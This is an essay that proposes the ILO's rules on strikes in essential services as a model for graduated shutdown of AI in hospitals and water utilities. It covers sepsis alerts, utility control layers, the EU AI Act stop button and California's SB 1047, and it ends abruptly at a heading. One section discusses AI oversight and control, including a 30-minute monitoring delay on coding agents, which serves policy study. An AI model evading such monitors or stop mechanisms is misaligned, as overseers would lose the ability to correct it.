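# The ILO's essential and minimum services as a model for graduated shutdown of AI in hospitals and utilities

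## AI in hospitals and water utilities, and what it means to withdraw it

Hospitals and water utilities use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that people or simpler software used to do, from watching patients for signs of illness to forecasting how much water a town will need. Sometimes an organisation has to turn off all or part of one of these systems while the service around it continues. The University of Michigan did this in April 2020 with the Epic Sepsis Model, a program from the health-records company Epic Systems. The program scores each patient's risk of sepsis, an infection that has begun to damage the patient's organs, and alerts hospital staff when the score passes a threshold. Three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first Covid-19 patient, nurses were complaining of too many alerts, and the university paused the alerts.

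Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted sepsis alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. The model's daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 three weeks before the first Covid-19 case to 1,363 three weeks after it, while the number of patients in the hospitals fell 35%. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Cancelled surgery can explain that increase, since the remaining patients were sicker, but nurses still had more alerts to answer. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were right, so any claim about harm, in either direction, is an inference.

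A nurse answering a false alarm in a pandemic can't be with another patient, but some of the alarms are real. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of what a hospital loses by switching the model off. The study followed the second version through 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. When it was right, its warning typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the health system, before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or a relevant test. Michigan paused the first version, which was less accurate, so it probably lost less by the pause in 2020 than it would now. It is also unclear how much the earlier warnings help patients, since Wong and colleagues noted in their 2021 paper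 that nobody had shown sepsis warning systems to improve outcomes reliably.

When something goes wrong with an AI system in a hospital or utility, there must be a way to settle how far to withdraw it and who should decide. The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and workers together set labour standards. Its rules on strikes could serve as a model because they already govern the partial withdrawal of services on which lives depend. The rules were not written for software, and whether their reasoning applies to it is an open question.

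### What the systems do

In hospitals, AI is most established in radiology, where it does much more than read scans. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (2026) divides the department's work into nine stages, including ordering the scan, booking it, choosing the settings and deciding which images a doctor should see first. AI tools exist throughout this process, and a fault in one can affect those used later. If the booking software wrongly predicts who will miss an appointment, the scanning slots get shorter. Hurried scans are more likely to blur, and the software that cleans up images then has worse images to work with.

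Other hospital systems score patients for risk, as the sepsis model does, or handle billing and appointments. Generative AI drafts notes and summaries, and its errors can go unnoticed in a record until somebody acts on them. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that a London patient was invited to diabetic screening because an AI-written summary falsely listed him as having diabetes. The summary also contained an invented hospital address. National Health Service officials attributed the incident to a one-off human error.

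A water utility may use AI to forecast demand, so that staff know how much water to treat and when to run the pumps, or to search pressure and flow readings for leaks. *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (2026) describes a prototype for Jordan, meant to reduce the water that a utility supplies but isn't paid for. The prototype simulates the network, flags readings that cross a threshold and uses a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) to write a report on the network's health, but it cannot open a valve. AI can also set chemical doses, which requires more care because too little disinfectant leaves germs in the water and too much is itself a hazard.

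### Advice, workflow and control

The disruption caused by withdrawing an AI system depends less on how capable the system is than on how the organisation has built it into its work. There are three cases.

**Advisory AI** gives a person information, and the person decides. *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection* (2026) reports a trial of advisory AI in an emergency department, where software marked possible fractures on children's X-rays on alternate days and doctors kept full authority over the diagnosis. The software was unavailable on about 16 study days when it should have been running, because of failed hard drives, a server that someone shut down by mistake, and a firewall. The doctors were already reading X-rays without it every other day, so the department had a working substitute.

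A hospital protocol can turn an AI system's advice into an order. Scientific American described this happening with a sepsis alert for a patient with damaged kidneys. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026), the hospital was in Henderson, Nevada, the patient was on dialysis, and the protocol called for intravenous fluids. A nurse objected that the fluids could overload the patient, and a physician stepped in and ordered a different treatment. The story rests on the nurse's account. The hospital would not discuss the case and said that it treats AI as a support to its staff's judgment. If her account is right, the software was less advisory in practice than the hospital's description suggests.

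**Workflow AI** is a system around which the organisation has arranged its staff and timetable, so that work slows or stops without it. *Risk inventory and mitigation actions for AI in medical imaging* (2025) examined a plan to let AI independently read screening mammograms in place of a physician. Participants listed a shutdown of the AI among the risks because it could delay diagnoses. They predicted this rather than observed it, but the mechanism is clear, since the physician who used to do the reading would no longer be on the rota.

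A hospital in Springfield, Ohio, is also using AI to replace dozens of telemetry technicians, who watch patients' heart rhythms on monitors and call a nurse in an emergency (Wilkins, 2026, *Community Outraged When Hospital Moves to Automate Healthcare Jobs With AI*). The hospital describes the change as an upgrade that brings information closer to the bedside. The technicians' union is meeting with administrators about what happens to its members. Once the technicians have left, switching off the new system will not bring them back to the monitors.

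**Control AI** adjusts equipment directly, changing the speed of a pump or the dose of a chemical without needing a person to approve each change. A faulty system may do physical damage before anyone notices, and an abrupt stop may leave a physical process uncontrolled.

The same product can fall under different headings in different places. A sepsis score that nurses only glance at in one ward may determine which patients they see first in another. A hospital therefore cannot tell from a software inventory what it can safely switch off.

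### Where AI sits in a utility's control system

Utilities run their pumps and treatment works through operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Engineers commonly describe it in layers, using the Purdue Model. The American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, used the model in joint guidance with seven partner agencies to show where AI is or could be used.

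| Level | What is there | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, pumps | Mainly a source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Small computers that regulate one process automatically | Light predictive models that spot anomalies, balance loads or keep a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Screens and software through which staff oversee one process | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to staff |
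| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems and historical records for the whole site | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to staff |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office systems | Language models and AI agents for analysis and paperwork |

Predictive models mostly belong at Levels 0 to 3 and language models at Levels 4 and 5, where they often work on data that the utility has copied out of the control network. Most of the uses in the table are advisory, except at Level 1, where a model inside a controller can affect the process within moments. In voluntary guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC urge caution with any AI that influences control directly, because a problem can escalate before staff know of it. They also say that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions.

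A fault in one layer can spread to the others. An AI agent (software that carries out tasks by itself) may have queued a work order or a change of setting before anyone switches it off. *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*, a November 2026 guest column in Water Online, addresses this problem.

### How common they are

In 2024, 71% of nonfederal acute-care hospitals in the United States reported using predictive AI in their records software, up from 66% the year before. The share was 86% among hospitals that belonged to a larger system and 37% among independent ones. Among hospitals using predictive AI, 92% used it to predict inpatients' risks in 2023, and that share held steady in 2024. The growth was in office work, where the share using it for billing rose from 36% to 61% and the share using it for scheduling rose from 51% to 67%.

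Generative AI arrived later and has spread quickly. *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports a survey in which 31.5% of hospitals had it in their records system and another 24.7% planned to within a year. Reported use is higher among individual doctors, though they may define use more broadly. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) cites the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, in which 81% of physicians used AI. All these figures measure adoption, so they don't distinguish a hospital that could drop its AI tomorrow from one that would have to cancel clinics.

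The data on water utilities are more limited. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* (2023) found that 12 of 49 randomly sampled large American utilities had used AI in some form, all of it experimental, manual or partial. That study is now old. Xylem, a company that sells water technology, cites a Bluefield Research count of 107 utility-led AI projects worldwide in 2025. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026) describes adoption as almost non-existent, based on a survey of 100 people in the industry. This is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the other figures.

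Direct control looks even rarer, although nobody seems to have counted how often it is used. The Jordanian prototype so far provides only monitoring and alerts. Its designers say it would need safety interlocks, a connection to the utility's control system, cybersecurity checks and a regulator's approval before it could act on a live network. In the United States, a Water Research Foundation project will test machine-learning control of wastewater disinfection at full scale, according to Water Online's *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning*. For most water utilities, an AI incident today would therefore mean bad advice or a missing forecast, while direct AI control of chlorine dosing is a future problem to plan for.

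### Incident, withdrawal, fallback

The term "AI incident" has no settled definition. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI in critical infrastructure and afterwards called for clarity on what counts as an incident and when an organisation should report it. A workable definition is an event in which an AI system harms someone, nearly does, or gives good reason to fear that it will. The cause may be a fault, an attack, or a change in the world that the system's training did not cover, as in the spring of 2020. It may also be the way people use a system that is working properly. *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (ICT&health, November 2026) reported that an American healthcare organisation had blocked a clinical AI tool after a physician entered information from more than 100 patient records into it.

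Withdrawal is any reduction in what an AI system does, from switching off one feature to removing the whole system. A graduated shutdown is withdrawal in planned steps, each matched to the danger of the system and the harm of losing it. A smaller step may not always be safer. Many hospitals mute sepsis alerts for a while after one has sounded, to spare the staff. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) modelled this muting on data from one regional health system and found that the prediction model's ability to tell patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not fell to 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off false alarms early, and the mute that follows then covers the hours in which the real warning would have come.

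The fallback is whatever takes over the work when the AI is withdrawn, whether people, simpler equipment or other software. CISA and ASD's ACSC want every AI-enabled process in a utility to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation, which assumes that somebody still knows how to run it by hand. Hospitals have some practice at working without their usual systems for reasons unrelated to AI. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438* (2025), from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, recounts a 2020 ransomware attack on a hospital in the Cleveland Clinic's network. The clinic disconnected the hospital to protect the rest of the network. Radiologists there wrote orders and reports on paper, viewed images on the scanner's own console, saved them to discs and communicated by phone and fax. The hospital kept going, but staff later had to match all of this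 material to each patient's chart and dictate the reports again.

### The parties

The developer, which some laws call the provider, makes or supplies the system and may be able to restrict it remotely. Some industrial devices come with built-in AI that needs an internet connection to work, so a utility can lose a function because of something that happens at the supplier. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise utilities to decide in advance under what conditions they would turn such features off, and to keep the ability to do so themselves.

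The operator, called the "deployer" in some laws, is the hospital or utility that uses the system. It made the decision at Michigan. But it may be unclear whose decision it is within the operator. One participant in CSET's workshop spoke of a "hot potato" that executives toss to one another, and three-quarters of American hospitals reported in 2024 that more than one body was accountable for evaluating their predictive AI. Some operators are trying to settle this early. Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that health systems now design the off switch before a tool goes live.

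Regulators set the conditions under which a system may run, and may have the power to order it off. But they are seldom present when an alert goes wrong, and staff are. The nurses' complaints led to the pause at Michigan, and a nurse's objection started the correction in Nevada. Staff are usually the fallback as well, so they have to make up for the system's withdrawal, whereas the strike rules deal with staff withdrawing their own work.

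Patients and water users bear the harm whether an AI system is withdrawn or kept running, and they often do not know the system exists. The London patient found out because he was invited to screening for a disease he did not have.

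## What the ILO rules say about strikes in essential services

During a strike, patients and water users may lose a service because of a dispute between other people. The ILO's Committee of Experts, which reviews how countries apply labour treaties, addressed this problem in the ILO's *Freedom of Association and Collective Bargaining* (1994), a survey of strike law around the world. The Committee acknowledged that outsiders sometimes feel they are the victims, and it allowed governments to limit strikes in a few services, under certain conditions.

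The ILO's committees start from a right to strike and accept that a state may restrict or prohibit strikes in certain services. The ILO itself bans no strikes, though it is often said to ban them in essential services. A state can also choose a milder restriction than a ban, even in a hospital, and let staff strike while a minimum service continues. The Committee of Experts wrote in 1994 that nothing prevents a government from choosing a minimum service where it could have justified a prohibition.

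### Where the rules come from

Two supervisory bodies developed most of the rules. The ILO's executive, the Governing Body, appoints the 20 members of one of them, the Committee of Experts, as individuals. They read governments' reports on the treaties and information from unions and employers' associations. They publish comments on particular countries and general surveys like the one of 1994.

The Committee on Freedom of Association handles complaints under the procedure in the ILO's *Compendium of rules applicable to the Governing Body* (2021). Governments, employers and workers each supply a third of its members, who sit in a personal capacity and try to decide unanimously. A union, an employers' organisation or a government can complain about a country whether or not that country has ratified the treaties on freedom of association. Nobody from the country may be present when the Committee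 hears the case. The Committee decides whether the country's law or practice respects freedom of association. It can propose that the Governing Body recommend changes, but it cannot fine a government or overturn a law.

The rules have therefore developed case by case. The ILO's *Freedom of Association* is a digest of the Committee's rulings. The paragraph numbers below refer to its 2006 edition; the numbering changed in the 2018 edition.

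### When a state may prohibit strikes

The Experts and the Committee on Freedom of Association both define essential services in the strict sense as those whose interruption would endanger the life, personal safety or health of all or part of the population. To decide whether a state may prohibit a particular strike, the Committee looks for "a clear and imminent threat" to life, personal safety or health (paragraph 581).

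This test excludes most of the reasons governments tend to give. The Committee called the effect of strikes on trade and commerce regrettable, but held that it does not make a service essential, because many legitimate strikes disrupt trade. It also accepted that a teachers' strike may have long-term consequences, but held that these do not justify a ban.

Whether a service is essential depends little on who owns it. The Experts look at the tasks that workers perform, so a private company can run an essential service, and state ownership doesn't make a service essential. Whether or not a service is essential, governments can restrict strikes by officials who exercise the state's authority, such as those who work in the courts, and can suspend all strikes for a limited time during an acute national emergency.

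The ILO survey explains why the definition of essential services has to be narrow. In 1994, some national laws counted as essential any service that affected public order, the general interest or economic development. In Guatemala, Pakistan, the Philippines and Romania, the authorities could make a service essential by declaring it so. A government with that power can prohibit any strike it objects to.

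The Committee has applied the definition to dozens of occupations. It has accepted that hospitals, electricity, water supply, the telephone service, fire-fighting, prisons and air traffic control may be essential services. It has denied that status to ports, banks, railways, the post, refuse collection, oil production, hotels, car factories and the computer services that collect taxes and excise duties.

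Oddly, providing food to schoolchildren and cleaning their schools may be essential, while teaching them is not. The digest gives no reason, but the definition suggests one, since hunger or a filthy classroom, unlike missed lessons, may soon make a child ill.

Using the lists without the test behind them would be a mistake. They record what the Committee decided about particular complaints, and the digest says only that the essential services "may be considered" essential. The Experts thought it undesirable, and perhaps impossible, to draw up a complete and fixed list, partly because the same strike does different damage in different places. A dock strike might be a nuisance in a country on a continent but quickly cause serious trouble on an island that imports its basic supplies.

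**A service can become essential during a strike.** Refuse collection is the standard example. It meets the definition once a strike lasts long enough, or covers a large enough area, for uncollected rubbish to endanger people's health (paragraphs 582 and 591). The ILO digest sets no number of days, and probably could not, because so much depends on the weather and the city.

The Committee has ruled that responsibility for suspending a strike on grounds of national security or public health should lie with an independent body that all the parties trust, not with the government (paragraph 571).

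**Some workers in an essential service keep the right to strike.** The Committee's examples are hospital labourers and gardeners (paragraph 593). A hospital is an essential service because patients may die if care stops, but a gardeners' strike does not stop care. The ruling establishes that a government must look at what each group of workers does, even after it has classified the institution as essential. It gives no general formula for sorting the staff, and many hospital jobs are harder to classify than the gardener's.

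Air traffic controllers can endanger people by working slowly or by calling in sick together, so the Committee applies the same principle to these partial withdrawals of labour as to a full walkout (paragraph 586).

### When a state may require a minimum service

A minimum service is the limited set of operations that must continue during a strike to meet users' basic needs. Most of the workers remain free to strike. Because this takes less away from them than a ban does, the supervisory bodies allow it in more places. Under paragraph 606 of the digest, a state may require a minimum service in:

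- essential services in the strict sense;
- other services, where a strike could become so long or so extensive that it causes an acute national crisis and endangers the population's normal living conditions;
- public services of fundamental importance.

The last of these categories is the loosest, and the digest does not define it. The examples suggest that the Committee has interpreted it fairly broadly. It has accepted minimum services on underground railways, in the post, and on ferries to islands, where a stoppage would cause the residents difficulty and inconvenience. It has also accepted one at the Mint, although a strike there poses no obvious danger to life. It found nothing wrong with a government requiring a minimum service from its animal health division during an outbreak of a highly contagious disease.

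The table sets the Committee's rulings on bans beside its rulings on minimum services.

| Service | May the state prohibit strikes? | May it require a minimum service? |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Yes, but not for staff such as gardeners | Yes |
| Water supply, electricity | Yes | Yes |
| Refuse collection | Only if the strike grows long or wide enough to endanger health | Yes |
| Ports | No, though the Experts noted the special position of islands | Yes |
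| Railways, underground | No | Yes |
| Banking, petroleum | No | Yes, by negotiation |
| Schools | No, except for principals and their deputies | Yes, in long strikes |
| Computing for tax collection | No | Not among the digest's examples |

A minimum service must be large enough to avoid danger to public health and safety, but small enough that the strike still puts pressure on the employer. If the service were so large that nobody noticed the strike, the employer would have no reason to negotiate. The Experts therefore wanted it to be "genuinely and exclusively" a minimum, limited to what is strictly necessary.

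How much work is strictly necessary depends on the wording used. In one ruling, the Committee limited the minimum to operations needed to avoid endangering people's lives or normal living conditions. The Experts' wording is wider and includes "the minimum requirements of the service", which could cover work that keeps an organisation functioning without directly protecting anyone. At a water utility, both versions would presumably cover pumping and disinfection but not a marketing campaign. They might differ on routine maintenance, which can wait a week without harm but might cause a lot of harm if delayed for a year.

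### The minimum safety service

Strikers may also have to maintain a **minimum safety service** to protect people and equipment from accidents. A state can require this in any industry, including one where a stoppage would harm nobody outside it.

The main ruling concerned a law that required unions and employers' organisations in every branch of the economy to ensure that the staff needed to keep machinery safe and prevent accidents stayed at work. If the two sides disagreed about who those staff were, an administrative arbitration tribunal decided. The Committee found these restrictions acceptable (paragraph 605). It has also called restrictions normal where they go no further than statutory safety requirements.

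At a water treatment works, for example, watching the stored chlorine during a strike is safety work, because a leak could injure people nearby. Someone would have to do it even if the works supplied no water. Keeping drinkable water flowing to houses is a minimum service, because its purpose is to meet the users' needs.

In practice the two can overlap, and the 1994 survey did not separate them as clearly as the digest does. The Experts described a minimum service that might meet users' basic needs or keep facilities running safely or without interruption. Their example was the blast furnace in a steelworks, which has to operate continuously. Steel is not an essential service, so a government could not prohibit a steelworkers' strike because of the furnace and could only require that enough people stay to look after it.

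### How the parties fix the minimum

The Experts held that workers' unions should be able to help define a minimum service if they wish, together with the employers and the public authorities, because it restricts the workers' main means of pressure. The definition covers which operations continue and how many people perform them.

The Committee on Freedom of Association gave several reasons for having the parties discuss the minimum service (paragraph 612). Discussion helps get the minimum right because the parties can exchange views carefully about what is strictly necessary in the circumstances. The other reasons concern fairness between opponents. Discussion helps keep the minimum from growing so large that the strike has no effect, and it makes the union less likely to blame a failed strike on an excessive minimum that somebody else imposed.

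Unions have a right to participate in setting the minimum service, but not to veto it. If the parties cannot agree, the Committee has been firm that an independent body should decide, rather than the labour ministry or the ministry or public enterprise involved in the dispute (paragraph 613). Where the government is the employer, a decision by a ministry would let the government determine how much of a strike against itself to allow.

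The Experts thought it highly desirable for the parties to negotiate the minimum service when there is no dispute, so that they can consider the question with some detachment. During a strike, the union has an incentive to understate how much work is necessary, and the employer to overstate it. The Committee adds that the provisions should be clear, strictly applied, and known to the people concerned in good time.

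Agreements made in advance will not settle everything, since nobody can foresee every strike. For the remaining difficulties, the ILO survey suggests that the parties might consider a joint or independent body that examines them quickly and without formalities, with the power to issue enforceable decisions. The Experts set no deadline for these decisions, and national laws differ on the details.

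This wish for speed is in some tension with the Committee's ruling in paragraph 614 that only the courts can say definitively whether a given minimum service was indispensable. The Committee reasoned that this requires thorough knowledge of how the enterprise works and of the strike's actual effects, and much of that knowledge is available only after the strike. The two positions are compatible if an independent body decides quickly during the strike and a court reviews the decision later. But by then, the decision may have restricted the strike more than necessary or left the public without something it needed.

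The rules also limit what a government may do when a union does not provide the agreed minimum service. The government should not dissolve the union or suspend its legal status, even if an independent court makes the final decision (paragraph 627). Some countries let the authorities requisition strikers, or order them back to work. The Experts thought the authorities could abuse this power to end disputes, and would allow it only in particularly serious circumstances, to keep essential services running.

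### What workers receive in return

A state that restricts or prohibits strikes in essential services owes the workers **compensatory guarantees**. A nurse who may not strike, for example, has lost her main way of making a hospital take a pay claim seriously, and the ILO's supervisory bodies do not accept that the importance of her work justifies leaving her without an alternative.

The safeguards for workers whose right to strike is restricted are chiefly conciliation and arbitration. In conciliation, an outsider helps the two sides reach their own agreement. If that fails, an outsider decides the dispute through arbitration. The Committee requires the proceedings to be adequate, impartial and speedy, and to let the parties take part at every stage. The award binds both sides, who must carry it out fully and promptly (paragraphs 596 and 597).

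The detailed rulings show how a government could formally meet these requirements while undermining them. In one case, a minister appointed all five members of the tribunal that arbitrated disputes in essential services. The Committee held that this called the tribunal's independence into question, and that unions and employers should each choose the members who represent them. Arbitrators must also appear impartial to both sides, because arbitration depends on both sides' confidence even when it is compulsory.

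Money can be another obstacle. A tribunal may award hospital staff a pay rise that the legislature then declines to fund. The Committee accepts that legislatures control budgets, but holds that they should not use this power to prevent compliance with an award. The parties can be required to pay for conciliation and arbitration, as long as the cost is reasonable and does not keep a poorer union from using them.

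If workers cannot strike, their employer should also lose the right to a lockout, in which it shuts them out to put pressure on them (paragraph 600).

Compensatory guarantees are part of the justification for a strike ban. The Experts wrote in a single sentence that a ban may be justified in essential services and that such guarantees must accompany it. A government that bans strikes must therefore provide them even if it has proved a clear and imminent threat to life. It is less clear what a government owes the few employees who have to work during a minimum service while their colleagues strike on behalf of them all. The ILO digest has no separate ruling on their case.

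### Whether the rules are law

The ILO's rules on strikes rest on Convention No. 87, its 1948 treaty on freedom of association, which does not mention strikes. The convention has 158 ratifications (Novitz and Hendy, 2026, *Workers do not Form Organizations to Play Cards*). Article 3 gives workers' organisations the right to organise their activities and formulate their programmes, and Article 10 describes their purpose as furthering and defending their members' interests. The ILO's supervisory bodies reasoned that a strike is one of the activities by which a union defends those interests.

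The ILO's supervisory bodies came gradually to the view that Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike. In 1952, in a case about Jamaica, the Committee on Freedom of Association described the right to strike as an essential part of trade union rights, but did not connect it to the Convention. The Committee of Experts suggested in 1959 that banning strikes might conflict with the Convention, and by 1992 it had concluded that Article 3 covers strikes.

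Employers' representatives at the ILO began to dispute this in 1989. Each year a committee of the International Labour Conference, the ILO's highest decision-making body, examines countries that may be breaking ILO treaties. In 2012 the employers refused to discuss cases involving the right to strike. They and the workers' representatives could not agree on which cases to examine, so the committee examined none. It has avoided mentioning the right to strike in its conclusions on Convention No. 87 ever since.

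The employers made two arguments. First, they said that the treaty's text does not mention a right to strike, and they pointed to preparatory documents that described the draft as dealing only with freedom of association. Second, they argued that the Experts' task was to examine how states apply the treaties, and that the ILO's constitution leaves their interpretation to the International Court of Justice. Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) adds a related complaint, that the member states never formally approved the Experts' broad reading. The Experts are also the only supervisory body without representatives of employers and workers, as Novitz and Hendy note, which helps explain why the employers directed their criticism at them.

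The complaint about authority has a reasonable answer, at least for essential services. The International Organisation of Employers had described the right to strike under the ILO standards as almost unrestricted. In an earlier article about public services, Novitz replied that the standards are clear and proportionate, and that governments, employers and workers developed them through deliberation in the Committee on Freedom of Association. Employers hold a third of the committee's seats, so they can't easily dismiss the lists and procedures as the invention of a few academics. However, members sit in a personal capacity, and the employers' group can say that their votes do not bind it.

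In November 2023 the ILO's Governing Body asked the International Court of Justice whether Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike. This was only the second request for an advisory opinion on the meaning of a labour convention, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *International Court of Justice advisory opinion recognizes the right to strike*. In *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87*, issued on 21 May 2026, the court held by ten votes to four that the Convention protects the right.

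The majority began with the ordinary meaning of "activities", which is broad enough to include a strike. Protecting strikes also suited the treaty's purpose, because strikes are one of the main tools workers use to improve their conditions. The judges found further support in two United Nations human rights treaties and in regional ones. They considered the drafting history inconclusive, so it did not support the employers' case. They declined to say that the member states had all come to agree on the point, because some had plainly objected.

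The four dissenters thought this went too far. Judge Tomka argued that the Convention protects the formation and internal running of organisations but does not extend to particular forms of economic action, according to UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026). Judge Xue called the opinion human rights advocacy rather than treaty interpretation. Pradhan (2026), in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, welcomes the result and agrees that the treaty would achieve little without a right to strike, but argues that the court needed stronger reasoning to respect the principle that states are bound by what they consent to.

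For essential services, the opinion's omissions matter most. The judges confirmed the right to strike but stated that they were not determining its "precise content, scope or conditions". They did not rule on the test of a clear and imminent threat, the lists of services or the procedure for fixing a minimum service. Those rules are exceptions to the right, and they still come from the same bodies as before.

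The International Court of Justice's opinion indirectly improves the standing of the ILO's supervisory bodies. The court said that it may give "great weight" to their pronouncements when it interprets Convention No. 87, but that it has no obligation to follow them. Vogt, in *The ICJ Upholds a Right to Strike Under Convention No. 87*, takes this as a comprehensive rejection of the employers' claim that the supervisory bodies exceeded their mandate. Vogt works for the Solidarity Center, a workers' rights organisation, and the opinion is more guarded than this reading suggests. An early draft of the question put to the court asked whether the Experts were competent to derive the right to strike from the Convention and to specify its limits. The Governing Body removed this part before it voted, and the court declined to put it back. Vogt has a point, because it would be strange for a court to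 give great weight to a body that was acting outside its powers, but the judges did not decide whether the supervisory bodies had exceeded their mandate.

The opinion is also advisory, so it binds no state by itself, though national courts may well rely on it. Many governments have restricted strikes regardless of the ILO committees' views. Wolters Kluwer cites a count by the International Trade Union Confederation in which 131 countries, or 87% of those surveyed, restricted or prohibited strikes in 2025. The confederation is not neutral, since it argued the workers' side before the court, but the number is so large that the ILO rules are better read as a standard for governments than as a description of what they do.

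The next argument will be about the limits of the right to strike. Before the court gave its opinion, the International Organisation of Employers said in *Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue* that it would keep pressing for the International Labour Conference to settle the matter, whatever the court decided. Vogt agrees that the limits are still open, but expects the Committee of Experts and the Committee on Freedom of Association to keep working them out, as they have since the 1950s.

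## The case for being able to stop the AI at once

The ILO rules begin with workers' freedom to stop work, and anyone who wants to limit that freedom has to justify the limit. Under one view of AI in hospitals and utilities, the same principle applies to the off switch, so an operator should be able to stop a faulty system immediately and completely without first proving that the service can manage without it. No single document sets out this view, but parts of it appear in European law, two American bills and recent safety engineering.

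### Speed, ignorance and incentives

An AI system that sets chemical doses can spoil a lot of water before a committee can meet. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) sets a design requirement that the people overseeing an AI system be able to notice a problem and intervene faster than the system can take any action that matters for safety. The study used public documents to examine a coding agent inside a generic AI company. According to one of those documents, OpenAI's monitoring reviews the company's own coding agents after a 30-minute delay, which would be far too long for a dosing pump. Some of the delays described in the paper are organisational, such as a warning waiting in a queue or a decision procedure taking so long that the order to stop comes too late.

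The argument from speed is strongest for control AI, which is still rare. Most hospital AI only advises. At Michigan, the extra sepsis alerts built up over weeks, long enough for a committee to meet several times.

To shut down only the faulty part of an AI system, staff must know which part that is, and early in an incident they often don't. If a radiology department's scans are blurred, the fault may be in the image software or in the booking software several stages earlier. Carlucci and colleagues note that the people in charge can misread a system even when they have data about it, because the data may be out of date or measure the wrong thing, or the important signal may be lost among routine ones. A complete stop requires much less diagnosis. Staff need to know how to work without the AI, but they can practise that beforehand and investigate the fault later.

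An immediate stop works only if it also reaches the tasks an AI agent has already queued or started. It cannot undo what other software has done with the agent's output.

The argument about incentives is probably the best of the three. A hospital manager who switches off an AI causes cancelled appointments that same day, and everyone knows who caused them, whereas leaving it on risks a harm that may never happen or may never be traced to the software. The paper by Carlucci and colleagues includes a scenario of this kind, in which someone knows the safe action but doesn't take it because it would do too much damage to the organisation or to them personally. A legal duty to keep AI-supported services running would add legal consequences for switching the AI off.

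Such a duty would also reward poor preparation. A hospital that has dismissed its telemetry technicians can truthfully say that switching off the AI that monitors heart rhythms would endanger patients. It would therefore have a better legal excuse for leaving a faulty system on than a hospital that kept its technicians. An operator that could declare its own AI indispensable would face much the same temptation as a government that can declare any service essential.

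But the people in charge may also become far too quick to stop a system after one bad incident, and fear of lawsuits could have the same effect on a hospital.

### The stop button in Article 14

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to do several things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, including understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, decide not to use it in a particular case, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

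At a waterworks, a stop button that cut the power to a dosing controller and left the valve where it was would hardly meet Article 14's requirement of a safe state. Otherwise, the article leaves a lot to the overseer's judgment. It sets no threshold of danger for using the button and does not require the overseer to weigh the loss of the service first. Regulators and developers have separate powers under the Act.

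Two annexes to the EU's AI Act determine which systems are high-risk. As adopted in 2024, Annex III includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, as well as systems for triaging emergency patients. Annex I lists product-safety laws, including the one on medical devices, through which many diagnostic programs come under the Act. A program that forecasts water demand or drafts letters to patients would probably fall outside both annexes.

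Article 14 does not yet apply to any of these systems. The duties for Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law extended the deadlines when it came into force six days earlier. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. A water utility will wait about another year for a legally required stop button, and a radiology department about 20 months. Until then, operators can ask for one in their contracts.

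### California's "full shutdown"

California's SB 1047 would have given the developer control over shutting down the AI. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) mainly covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant ending the training of the model and the operation of every copy and derivative that the developer controlled. The developer also had to describe in detail, in a written safety protocol, the conditions that would lead it to enact a full shutdown.

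The bill required a developer enacting a full shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk that the shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Its definition of critical infrastructure included anything whose loss would have a debilitating effect on public health or safety, so a water supply or a large hospital would presumably qualify.

The drafters had evidently thought about services that might depend on a model, but the clause gave those services little protection. It did not require the developer to warn the operators, wait until they were ready, or keep part of the model running for them. The developer also probably would not have known which of its customers could manage without the model.

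The shutdown would also have affected hospitals unevenly. The bill would not have covered a sepsis score, which is far too small a model. A note-writing assistant that relied on a very large model over the internet could have stopped without notice, while a hospital running its own copy of the same model would have kept it. For hospitals and utilities, Newsom was right to object in his veto message that the bill selected models by cost and size and ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings.

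### What Montana proposed and what it enacted

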